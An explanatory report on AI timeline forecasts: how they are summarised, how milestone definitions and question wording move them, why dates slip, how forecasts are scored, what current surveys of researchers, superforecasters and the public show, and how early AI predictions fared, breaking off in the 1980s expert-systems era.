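# AI Timelines and Slowdowns: How Forecasts Are Revised, How Accurate They Have Been, and How to Plan for Delay

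## What is an AI timeline, and what does it mean for one to slip?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated level of ability, most often the level at which it can do the work that people do. AI researchers, professional forecasters, company heads and members of the public all make them. Timelines have shortened quickly for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most or all cognitive work at least as well as people. The philosopher Toby Ord recounts in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that the average AGI forecast on Metaculus, a website where volunteers post and update predictions, fell from about 50 years away to about five within a five-year window. Before ChatGPT, a "short" timeline meant about 10 to 20 years, which is now roughly what many sceptics expect.

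Forecast dates also move later, and people then say that the timeline has slipped. Knowing what the date represented helps explain what changed.

### A spread of years

A forecast given as a single year, such as "2031", is shorthand for a probability distribution over the years in which the milestone might arrive, including some chance that it never does. The table gives an invented example of a forecast someone might hold at the start of 2027.

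| Arrival | Chance of arrival in this period | Chance of arrival by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6% | 6% |
| 2028 | 16% | 22% |
| 2029 | 13% | 35% |
| 2030 | 10% | 45% |
| 2031 | 8% | 53% |
| 2032–2041 | 20% | 73% |
| 2042–2061 | 12% | 85% |
| 2062–2101 | 10% | 95% |
| Never | 5% | – |

The mode, the single most likely year, is 2028. (The 20% for 2032–2041 is spread over ten years, or only 2% a year.) Yet this forecaster gives the milestone only a 22% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. The median, the year in which the running total passes 50%, is 2031.

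The mean, or average, can't include the last row because "never" has no numerical value. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a short online note on this confusion, suggests averaging only the cases in which AGI does arrive. If each long period is counted at its midpoint, that mean is about 2039. The same set of beliefs can therefore give 2028, 2031 or 2039, depending on how it is summarized.

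The median usually falls later than the mode because these distributions are lopsided. The milestone cannot arrive in the past, so the early side ends at the present, while the late side extends for decades. The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts and scenarios, adds that projected growth in computing power and in the research workforce slows over time, which spreads late arrivals over more years.

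Real forecasts have this shape. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project is well known for his short timelines. His distribution, as Ord described it in 2026, peaks in 2028 but gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Its median is 2030, and its middle 80% runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord's distribution, for a somewhat different milestone, has a median of 2038 and an 80% range from three to a hundred years away.

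When someone gives a single year, they probably mean the median, though one reader replied to the online note that he usually thinks in modes. Confusing the two can make a forecast seem to have slipped when it hasn't. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists several newspaper reports that made this mistake. Ord would rather not give a single year, since most people hear it as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining". AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* proposes giving two years with their probabilities instead, for example a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

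Such a curve can be read by picking a year and finding the chance, or by picking a chance and finding the year. Epoch AI, a research institute, summarises Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" study both ways. The study estimated the computation that AGI would need by comparison with the brain. Epoch's summary gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, or equivalently a 10% date of 2031, a median of 2052 and a 90% date beyond 2100. A consistent forecaster would give the same curve either way, but survey respondents do not. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) gave half of their respondents fixed chances and asked for the years, and gave the rest fixed years and asked for the chances. The first group placed the 50% point for human-level machines 17 years away, and the second placed it 34 years away. Nobody knows which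 version of the question gives the more accurate answer.

### The milestones

A date means nothing until one knows what should happen on it. The milestones in common use form a rough ladder.

The automated coder is one of the less demanding milestones. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) places it at the point where an AI company would rather lay off all of its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This milestone covers only software engineering at AI companies, so a system could reach it without being a good lawyer or being able to do physical work.

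Definitions of AGI vary. The AI Futures Project defines it as a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, uses a less demanding definition, which requires AI to do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, who co-founded Epoch AI, instead forecast the year in which AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Ord prefers the term "transformative AI", which he judges by the effects it could have on the world, such as doubling the rate of technological progress. He thinks these vague terms are still useful when the technology is far off but work badly as it gets close, and he notes that an article in *Nature* has already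 argued that current systems count as AGI.

In its survey series, AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Every task" includes physical work, and most definitions of AGI have no cost requirement like "more cheaply". The surveys also define full automation of labour, which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both milestones, AI Impacts tells respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so a job counts as automatable once someone could build the machine, even if no employer has bought one.

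Survey respondents expect full automation of jobs decades later than HLMI, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. In the 2023 survey, the 50% date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. The gap remains in the latest round, answered in December 2024, with dates of 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report.

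Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and suggest possible reasons, though they don't claim to explain it. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The other question follows a series about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and thinking about real jobs may make people more cautious. Some respondents may also have taken it to include adoption, despite the instruction. This is plausible because Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake when they describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment. Whatever the cause, the wording of a question can shift a headline forecast by decades, even when forecasters don't disagree about machines.

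### Who makes the forecasts

The largest samples come from surveys of AI researchers. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues, and they acknowledge that these people are experts in AI research, not forecasting. Superforecasters are people, usually generalists, with a proven record in forecasting tournaments. The two kinds of expertise can lead to different forecasts. In a pilot study that appears in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants estimated the probability that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%.

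Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus pool participants' estimates and update as participants change their minds. Modellers specify how inputs such as computing power turn into ability, estimate each quantity and calculate a date. They still use judgement. For example, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project adjusted his model's median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for mistakes in the model that he could not identify. Scenarios such as the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* describe one course of events in detail, and the year in a scenario's title need not be its authors' median.

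Company leaders tend to give early dates, and they have a commercial interest in being believed. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute runs monthly surveys for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) that make it possible to compare experts' forecasts with the public's.

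### Three ways for a date to slip

Suppose a forecaster moves her median from 2031 to 2034. Journalists will probably report that AI progress has slowed, and they may be right. Progress slows when some measured quantity, such as the length of tasks AI can complete, grows more slowly than before.

But her date can slip while progress is speeding up. Suppose a measure of ability doubled last year and she expected it to quadruple this year, but it only tripled. Progress sped up but fell short of her expectation, so she moves her date later. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that events were running at roughly 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. That figure measures progress against a very fast scenario, not against the pace a year earlier. Likewise, a forecaster who had expected a slowdown has no reason to change her date when it comes.

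A timeline can also slip because the forecaster changed her method. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the group's earlier model and moved its median for the full automation of coding about three to five years later. The group attributes this mainly to better modelling of how much AI speeds up AI research, and says the remodelling changed its views more than the new evidence did. A change of method can make a forecast more trustworthy, but it is not evidence about how fast AI improved in 2025.

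A forecast's median can slip simply because time passes without an arrival, and people easily mistake this for the forecaster changing her mind. If 2027 and 2028 pass with no arrival, the first 22% in the table drops out and the remaining 78% is rescaled to 100%. The new median is where the running total from 2029 onwards reaches 39%, half of 78%, which happens at the end of 2035. The median has slipped by more than four years over two years, although the forecaster has not changed her relative odds for the later years.

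### Slowdowns by shortage and by choice

Progress can slow because chips, electricity, money, data or good ideas run short, which is a technical slowdown. Companies or governments can also decide to go more slowly, which is a deliberate slowdown. Sarma and colleagues list conditions that might bring on another "AI winter", a long period of stagnation in research. The list includes a technical plateau, a computing bottleneck and tight credit, which are shortages, and regulation, which is a choice. It also includes public backlash, which could cause either kind of slowdown by frightening investors or moving legislators.

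A forecaster has to decide whether to allow for such choices. A conditional forecast holds only if something else is true. The HLMI dates, for example, assume that science continues undisturbed. Until August 2026, it was unclear whether the AI Futures Project's forecasts allowed for government intervention. Its documents implied that they did, but some of its authors were assuming there would be none. Lifland and colleagues then made all of the group's forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible.

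A forecast that assumes no slowdown can differ greatly from one that allows for the possibility. Suppose the chance of AGI by the end of 2031 is 50% if nobody holds development back, but there is a 30% chance of a government slowdown, which would lower the chance of AGI by that date to 10%. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%. The 50% and the 38% are consistent, because only the first assumes no slowdown. If governments do step in and 2031 passes without AGI, nobody can score the 50% forecast, because its condition was never met.

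Conditions can also raise an estimate. In the pilot study where superforecasters estimated 8%, forecasters' estimates rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives a 22% chance that an AI milestone will be reached by the end of 2028, and it isn't reached. That single outcome is very little evidence about whether 22% was the right figure, so judging a forecaster requires looking at many forecasts.

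One test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and outcomes: of all the events to which a forecaster gives 70%, about 70% should happen. A common measure of overall accuracy is the Brier score, which bears the name of the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For each forecast, take the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square the difference, and average the results over all *N* forecasts:

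Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

Anna, Ben and Carla each forecast ten yes-or-no questions about what AI will do by the end of next year, and seven of the events happen. Anna gave each event a 70% chance. The seven that happened contribute 0.3² = 0.09 each and the three that did not contribute 0.7² = 0.49 each, so her score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. Ben gave each event 90%, and his score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25, the same as if he had answered 50% to every question. Carla gave 90% to the seven events that happened and 20% to the three that did not, and she scores 0.019. Anna was perfectly calibrated but had no idea which events would happen. Carla was a little underconfident, but she scored best because she knew much more about which events would happen.

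Nobody can yet calculate such a score for AGI forecasts, because too few of the forecast dates have passed. Sarma and colleagues count this lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. People can score forecasts of smaller, nearer-term things, such as test results or company revenues. It is an assumption, though a reasonable one, that a forecaster who does well on those will also do well on the date of AGI.

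## What do experts, superforecasters and the public expect now?

AI researchers in the latest large survey gave human-level machines a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. A separate panel of experts expects AGI in about 2050, and members of the public expect slower progress than the panel does.

The researchers' date comes from a survey series that began in 2016. Its latest results appeared in September 2026, in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The other dates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the American public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

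| Who answered | When | Milestone | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | December 2024 | HLMI | 2042 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Full automation of labour | 2098 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AI completes 8-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 |
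| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2028 |
| LEAP public sample | April–May 2026 | The same | 2037 |

### AI researchers

The AI Impacts results were more than 18 months old when they came out. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues, such as the NeurIPS and ICML conferences. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after excluding replies from people it had invited by mistake.

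In the 2016 survey, the 50% date for HLMI was 2061. It was 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. (For the 2022 survey, AI Impacts now gives 2060.)

Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which ML researchers expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved only about two years earlier. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported that HLMI had gone from 45 years away to 37, but six of those eight years had passed since 2016. Over the next fourteen months, which included the release of ChatGPT, the expected date moved 12 or 13 years earlier. The date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116 over the same fourteen months, and to 2098 by December 2024.

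Each survey round invites people who have recently published at the chosen venues, so results can change between rounds because people changed their minds or because different people answered. AI Impacts kept most of the questions identical between 2022 and 2023, but went from about 700 participants at two venues to 2,778 at six. Grace and colleagues checked for bias in who took part in 2023 and found that most groups responded at similar rates. The new sample therefore seems unlikely to explain most of such a large jump.

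AI Impacts calculates the 50% date by averaging all the researchers' probabilities into one curve and finding the year in which that curve reaches 50%. This is different from taking the median researcher's answer, because a confident minority can pull the average far from the median. If three researchers give a 10%, a 20% and a 90% chance of HLMI by 2040, the average is 40% but the median is 20%. A later reanalysis on the AI Impacts website uses medians instead, and shows how widely the middle half of the researchers disagree.

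The sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on. Including more of their staff might not make the average forecast earlier, even though the heads of these companies give early dates. LEAP found few differences between professional groups in its first three waves. Of the institute's 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, only 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. But only 20 of the panel's industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, which is too few to settle what those companies' researchers think.

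A newer and much smaller survey points to far earlier dates. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press report. About two-thirds thought that AGI already existed (22.3%) or expected it within two years (24.3%) or in three to five years (19.4%). Yet 52.4% of the sample thought that AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, so at least some of them must expect that breakthrough soon.

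Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. This definition is much easier to satisfy than that of HLMI. Cybernews also ran its survey almost two years after AI Impacts did. It had only 103 respondents, so it is weak evidence that researchers in general have moved their dates that far.

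### How wording moves the answer

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, asking for the probability of HLMI by given years, instead of the year for given probabilities, moved the HLMI date by 17 years. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moved it by 69 years. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing shifts the date by 10 to 15 years within a single definition. This shift is about as large as the change in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023, so anyone comparing two surveys should check the question format before concluding that opinion has changed.

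The gap between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for occupations is much smaller for early arrival. Grace and colleagues report a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 10% chance of full automation of occupations by 2037, ten years apart. Researchers asked about occupations gave early success a similar chance, but they thought a long delay was much more likely.

The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, introduced the results under the heading "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions". Respondents expected the automation of all occupations 69 years later than machines that can do every task. Some forecasters reply that an occupation may involve more than the tasks one could list for it, which would explain the later dates for occupations. That could justify some gap, but 69 years is a long time to automate what is left of a job once machines can do every task in it.

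Journalists and commentators have mostly reported the earlier date, the one for HLMI. The AI Impacts reanalysis found that the HLMI figures had circulated far more widely than those for full automation. When Grace announced the 2022 results, she acknowledged that leaving out the full-automation answers biased the headline forecast.

The reanalysis combines both questions into one estimate. Its 20% date is a year later than the 50% date in the usual HLMI headline from the same 2023 survey. Part of the difference comes from using medians instead of averages. The two estimates give very different impressions of the field.

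People give different answers when a question fixes the years than when it fixes the probabilities, plausibly because they hesitate to give extreme answers. Someone asked for the chance of HLMI within ten years may choose a low percentage because the event sounds dramatic, which makes arrival look later. Someone asked for the year in which the chance reaches 50% may avoid years beyond their own lifetime, which makes arrival look earlier.

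Wording can have even larger effects on the probabilities of very unlikely events. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people about the chance of human extinction by 2100. When they answered in percent, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. This shows that respondents may not have a settled number in mind when they answer a survey, though answers about AGI dates aren't necessarily as unstable, because people find tiny probabilities especially hard to express.

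In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, argues that people underrate the survey's method because of misunderstandings. The large samples make the results less likely to be flukes, but they can't correct for the effects of wording, because everyone who gets a question sees the same wording.

### LEAP's dates for AGI

LEAP started in June 2025 with more than 300 experts and 60 superforecasters. Its experts include economists and policy specialists, whom AI Impacts does not survey.

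In the eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, judged against human performance in 2025. The system must win on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation and cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. A footnote to the results instead describes the milestone as exceeding the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which would be a higher standard.

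Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that such a system exists, and the year in which they would expect this agreement if it happens. This is only an indirect forecast of when the system will exist. The experts' median probability was 80%, and their median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

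The institute asks about agreement because people have to judge whether AGI has arrived. No instrument can measure whether a system outperforms strong professionals in every office job. The forecast therefore combines a view about technology with a view about how people will interpret it. If AI met the definition in 2040 but half the panel did not accept this until 2045, the correct answer would be 2045. The panel might also agree too early, if a system impressed members but still failed in occupations they knew little about. The institute plans to run LEAP only until 2028, so a majority in 2050 would have to come from a later or hypothetical version of the panel.

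The 2050 date also leaves out the cases in which agreement never comes before 2100. Multiplying the 80% by the conditional chances puts them back:

- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

On these figures, the chance that most panelists will have agreed by 2050 is 40%. It reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, probably in the late 2050s. These estimates are approximate because the 80% and the dates are separate medians and may not describe any one expert's view. For superforecasters, the same calculation gives a 40% chance by 2047.

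These dates are hard to compare with those of the AI researchers. The researchers' date is 2042, earlier than the panel's 2050, even though two differences should have made it later. The researchers' milestone, HLMI, is harder in most respects, because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. They also answered more than a year before the panel, when AI was less capable.

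Some of the difference may come from the need for agreement, and some from the HLMI question's assumption that science continues without disruption. The groups may also really disagree. However, the researchers' date for full automation was 2098, so the panel's forecast falls between the researchers' answers to two nearly identical questions. It is hard to conclude from these forecasts that either group is more optimistic.

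### The dispute over slow, moderate and rapid progress

Respondents to LEAP's first wave forecast how far AI would have come by the end of 2030. They read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress and estimated what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each one as the best match for reality. The scenarios covered what AI could do reliably and at no more than the cost of a human professional, whether or not anyone had adopted it.

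In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person around eight hours. It can write literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and produce three-minute songs as good as those from a major record label. Some household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher, though more slowly than most people. AI still rarely solves difficult scientific problems in a new way, and no car can drive itself under all conditions.

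After the first results came out in November 2025, an online critic objected that the slow scenario already described very fast progress and was close to AGI. Panelists who expected less progress had no lower option to choose. Forecasters on Metaculus did not expect comparable household robots until mid-2032.

A co-author of LEAP's report, replying in a personal capacity, pointed out that panelists only had to choose the best match, so someone who expected very little progress could still choose "slow". He added that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, and that describing more possibilities would have made the survey longer and the answers less careful.

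The reply answers the objection that pessimists had no option that fit their view. But calling a scenario "slow" also suggests to respondents what normal progress looks like, and asking for the "best match" doesn't remove that suggestion. The scenarios also combined software and robotics, so a panelist who expected excellent programming systems and poor household robots had to decide which mattered more. The percentages don't show how panelists made that choice.

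A second objection was that the institute's announcement had presented vote shares as probabilities. Panelists had forecast shares of a future vote, but the announcement said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. The two measures can differ widely. For example, a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election.

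Suppose two panelists both answer 30% for the rapid scenario. The first is sure that progress will be ambiguous and that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid", so she thinks a majority for "rapid" is almost impossible. The second sees a 30% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone will choose "rapid", and otherwise expects nobody to choose it. Her answer of 30% is the average over those two outcomes, and she gives a majority for "rapid" a 30% chance.

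The author at first defended calling the results probabilities. He argued that asking people to predict the panel's judgement is an established technique, and that it lets the institute reward accurate forecasts on questions with no objective answer. But by early December 2025, the institute had changed the wording in both *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* and the announcement. In the corrected version, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Articles written before the correction may still give the 23% as a probability.

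The AGI question in the eighth wave also relies on the panel's judgement, but it avoids this flaw because it asks for the probability that more than half the panel agrees, which is one definite event.

### The public

LEAP's public sample has about 1,400 members. In the first three waves, their median forecast was for less AI progress than the experts' in 71% of cases and for more in 21%. For example, the median expert expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while the public expected 12%.

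The difference is clearest for METR's time horizon, which measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The median forecast was 2037 for the public, 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters.

For the near future, the three groups almost agreed. When the wave opened, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, the superforecasters' was 3.5 and the public's was 3. (METR published a value of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the wave had even closed.)

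Together, the answers imply that progress will slow sharply. The experts expected the horizon to slightly more than double in about eight months, from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, but they expected a similar proportional increase, to eight hours, to take until 2030. The public expected the horizon to double by the end of 2026 and then take about a decade to grow from three hours to eight. Only the superforecasters' dates are compatible with anything like the earlier pace, and even they expected some slowing.

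Perhaps many panelists expect a slowdown. Or they may have answered the two questions separately, without working out the growth rate their answers implied. The second explanation seems at least as likely for the public, since few people would predict a decade-long near-standstill if they saw it on a graph.

The public's views have also changed less since 2025. LEAP's first and eighth waves, nine months apart, included the same question about the impact AI will have had by 2040. Panelists answered on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

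| Group | Average level expected, 2025 | Average level expected, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Unlike the AI Impacts series, this comparison follows the same people over time. Although the average forecasts rose, 74% of people stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one. Superforecasters changed their forecasts most and ended close to where the experts had begun.

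It isn't clear how well LEAP's public sample represents Americans. It consists largely of people who had been especially engaged in earlier studies, and the institute weights their answers to match the national population. Weighting can correct for age or income, but not for any difference in thinking between keen survey participants and people who ignore surveys.

A national poll provides a rough check on LEAP's public sample, although it covers AI's effects and not its arrival date. In 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, according to Portfolio. In LEAP's eighth wave, 42% of the public sample did. The shares of experts who expected a positive effect were almost identical, at 56% in Pew's survey and 57.5% in LEAP's. Different answer options may explain part of the gap between the two public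 samples, and opinion may have shifted between the surveys. But if LEAP's public volunteers are unusually interested in and hopeful about AI, their 2037 date may be a poor guide to what most Americans expect.

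## What happened to forecasts when AI progress slowed in the past?

The best-known early forecasts of human-level AI were decades too early. Progress disappointed people in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and a few forecasters responded by moving their dates later. Most researchers published no dates, so we know much more about how wrong the early optimists were than about how anyone changed their mind.

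### The early predictions

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that machines could already think, learn and create. The address, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements.

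The chess prediction came true 30 years late. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, with vastly more computing power than Simon's generation had (Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). Deep Blue could do very little besides play chess, although many early researchers had expected a great chess program to reveal how intelligence works in general. Even a perfect forecast of the chess date would therefore have been a poor guide to the date of human-level AI.

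| Made in | Forecaster | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | Computer chess champion by 1967 | It took until 1997 |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines able to do any human work by 1980 | They couldn't |
| 1962 | I. J. Good | Explosive progress in science, led by machines, around 1978 | By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994 |
| 1967 | Marvin Minsky | AI "substantially solved" within a generation | It wasn't |
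| 1970 | Minsky, according to a journalist | Average human intelligence by 1973–1978 | Minsky denied saying it |

People usually cite Simon's prediction about human work from a 1965 book that reprinted it. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed early AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks the prediction's reputation for hype is partly undeserved. In the same passage as the prediction, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face. But that was a point about which jobs it would pay to give to machines, not about which jobs machines could do. Although his prediction left out the "more cheaply" part of HLMI, it was just as sweeping about what machines would be able to do, and it was wrong.

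The 1970 quotation is much less reliable. The journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that the robot Shakey could travel about the moon for months without instructions, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. One researcher who had spent time with Darrach said that many of the article's quotations were made up or taken out of context. Minsky's 1967 prediction is a better guide to his views because he published it himself.

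Good, a British mathematician, is the only one of the four who left a series of dates. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", if it came within a century at all. That range runs from about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he named 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine, one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, in about 1994, give or take ten years.

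Good's date had moved 16 years later in eight years, so the remaining wait had grown from 16 years to 24. The passing of time alone can't explain this, because in 1970 even the earliest year in his 1959 range still lay ahead. He must have changed his mind, predicted a different milestone, or both. An ultraintelligent machine is harder to build than a useful artificial brain, though he expected the brain to lead quickly to the machine. His revision came three years before the date that many histories give for the first AI winter.

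### What other computer scientists expected

Most early AI papers gave no opinion on when human-level AI would arrive, so the famous predictions come from people who chose to make them. The first known survey on the question was done in 1972. Donald Michie, who led Britain's most important AI laboratory, in Edinburgh, published the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists in 1973. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. Muehlhauser reads the results as showing that 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years.

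The median answer was 50 years, which pointed to 2022. Grace (2015) notes in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost all the surveys she knew of from later decades gave a shorter wait, typically 30 to 40 years. Respondents seem to have had only five options, so some who would have said 35 years may have chosen 50. Even so, these researchers were far less hopeful than Simon or Minsky. They also greatly outnumber the other forecasters of their time, as Grace counted 63 of them and only 11 other predictions from before 1980 in the main collection of AI forecasts.

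The poll took place 15 years after Simon's address, so it can't show whether most computer scientists had always been cautious or became so after the early promises failed. Some were cautious from the start. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet on what an existing IBM computer could eventually do, and John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?"

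Muehlhauser guesses that a week or so of serious study in the 1960s would have put his views closer to those of Shannon and Pierce than to those of Simon and Minsky, especially if he had read the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 critique of AI. He admits he can't be sure, since he read Dreyfus knowing how the next 50 years had gone.

### The funding cuts of the 1970s

In 1966, an American advisory committee found that no machine could translate general scientific text and that none was likely to soon. The government then cancelled its funding for machine translation, a branch of AI.

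The better-known cut came in Britain, where the Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to survey the field. In *Artificial Intelligence*, he gave a lay person's view after two months of reading and talking to researchers. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), he approved of factory automation and of computer models in psychology and neurology, but was dismissive of research into AI for its own sake. The council published his report in 1973. According to a leading AI textbook, the government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

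Lighthill's report is weaker evidence of a technical slowdown than its reputation suggests. The historian Jon Agar shows in *What is science for?* (2020) that the council steered the supposedly independent report in advance. Thomas Haigh, also a historian, writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM) that the council commissioned it specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory.

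Also in 1973, the US Congress barred the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the main sponsor of AI, from funding work without a direct military purpose. Congress was worried about military influence over universities, not about the rate of progress in AI.

Haigh argues that there was no general AI winter in the 1970s. The AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out and 3,500 by mid-1978. The association as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Any shortage of money hit hardest at a few famous laboratories, whose members later wrote the memoirs. But a field can attract members while its hardest problems stay unsolved.

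Researchers lowered their expectations. The histories that Muehlhauser read agree that by the mid-1970s most AI researchers had realised how hard human-level AI would be. According to the roboticist Hans Moravec, John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade. In 1977 McCarthy told a reporter that it would take "five to 500 years" and would need conceptual breakthroughs.

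McCarthy's range is too wide to be much use for planning, but it was a reasonable revision. Forecasters can estimate how long more of the same work will take, but not when someone will come up with a missing basic idea. If they decide that such an idea is needed, their range of plausible dates should widen as well as move later.

### The collapse of expert systems

AI recovered in the early 1980s through expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from interviews with human specialists. The most famous, XCON, began with 480 rules and worked out which parts each order of Digital Equipment Corporation's VAX computers needed. The company claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

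Governments also invested in AI after Japan announced its Fifth Generation project in 1981, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The United States responded with an industrial research consortium and the Strategic Computing Initiative, a military programme whose test cases included a self-driving vehicle. Britain's Alvey programme restored the funding lost after Lighthill's report.

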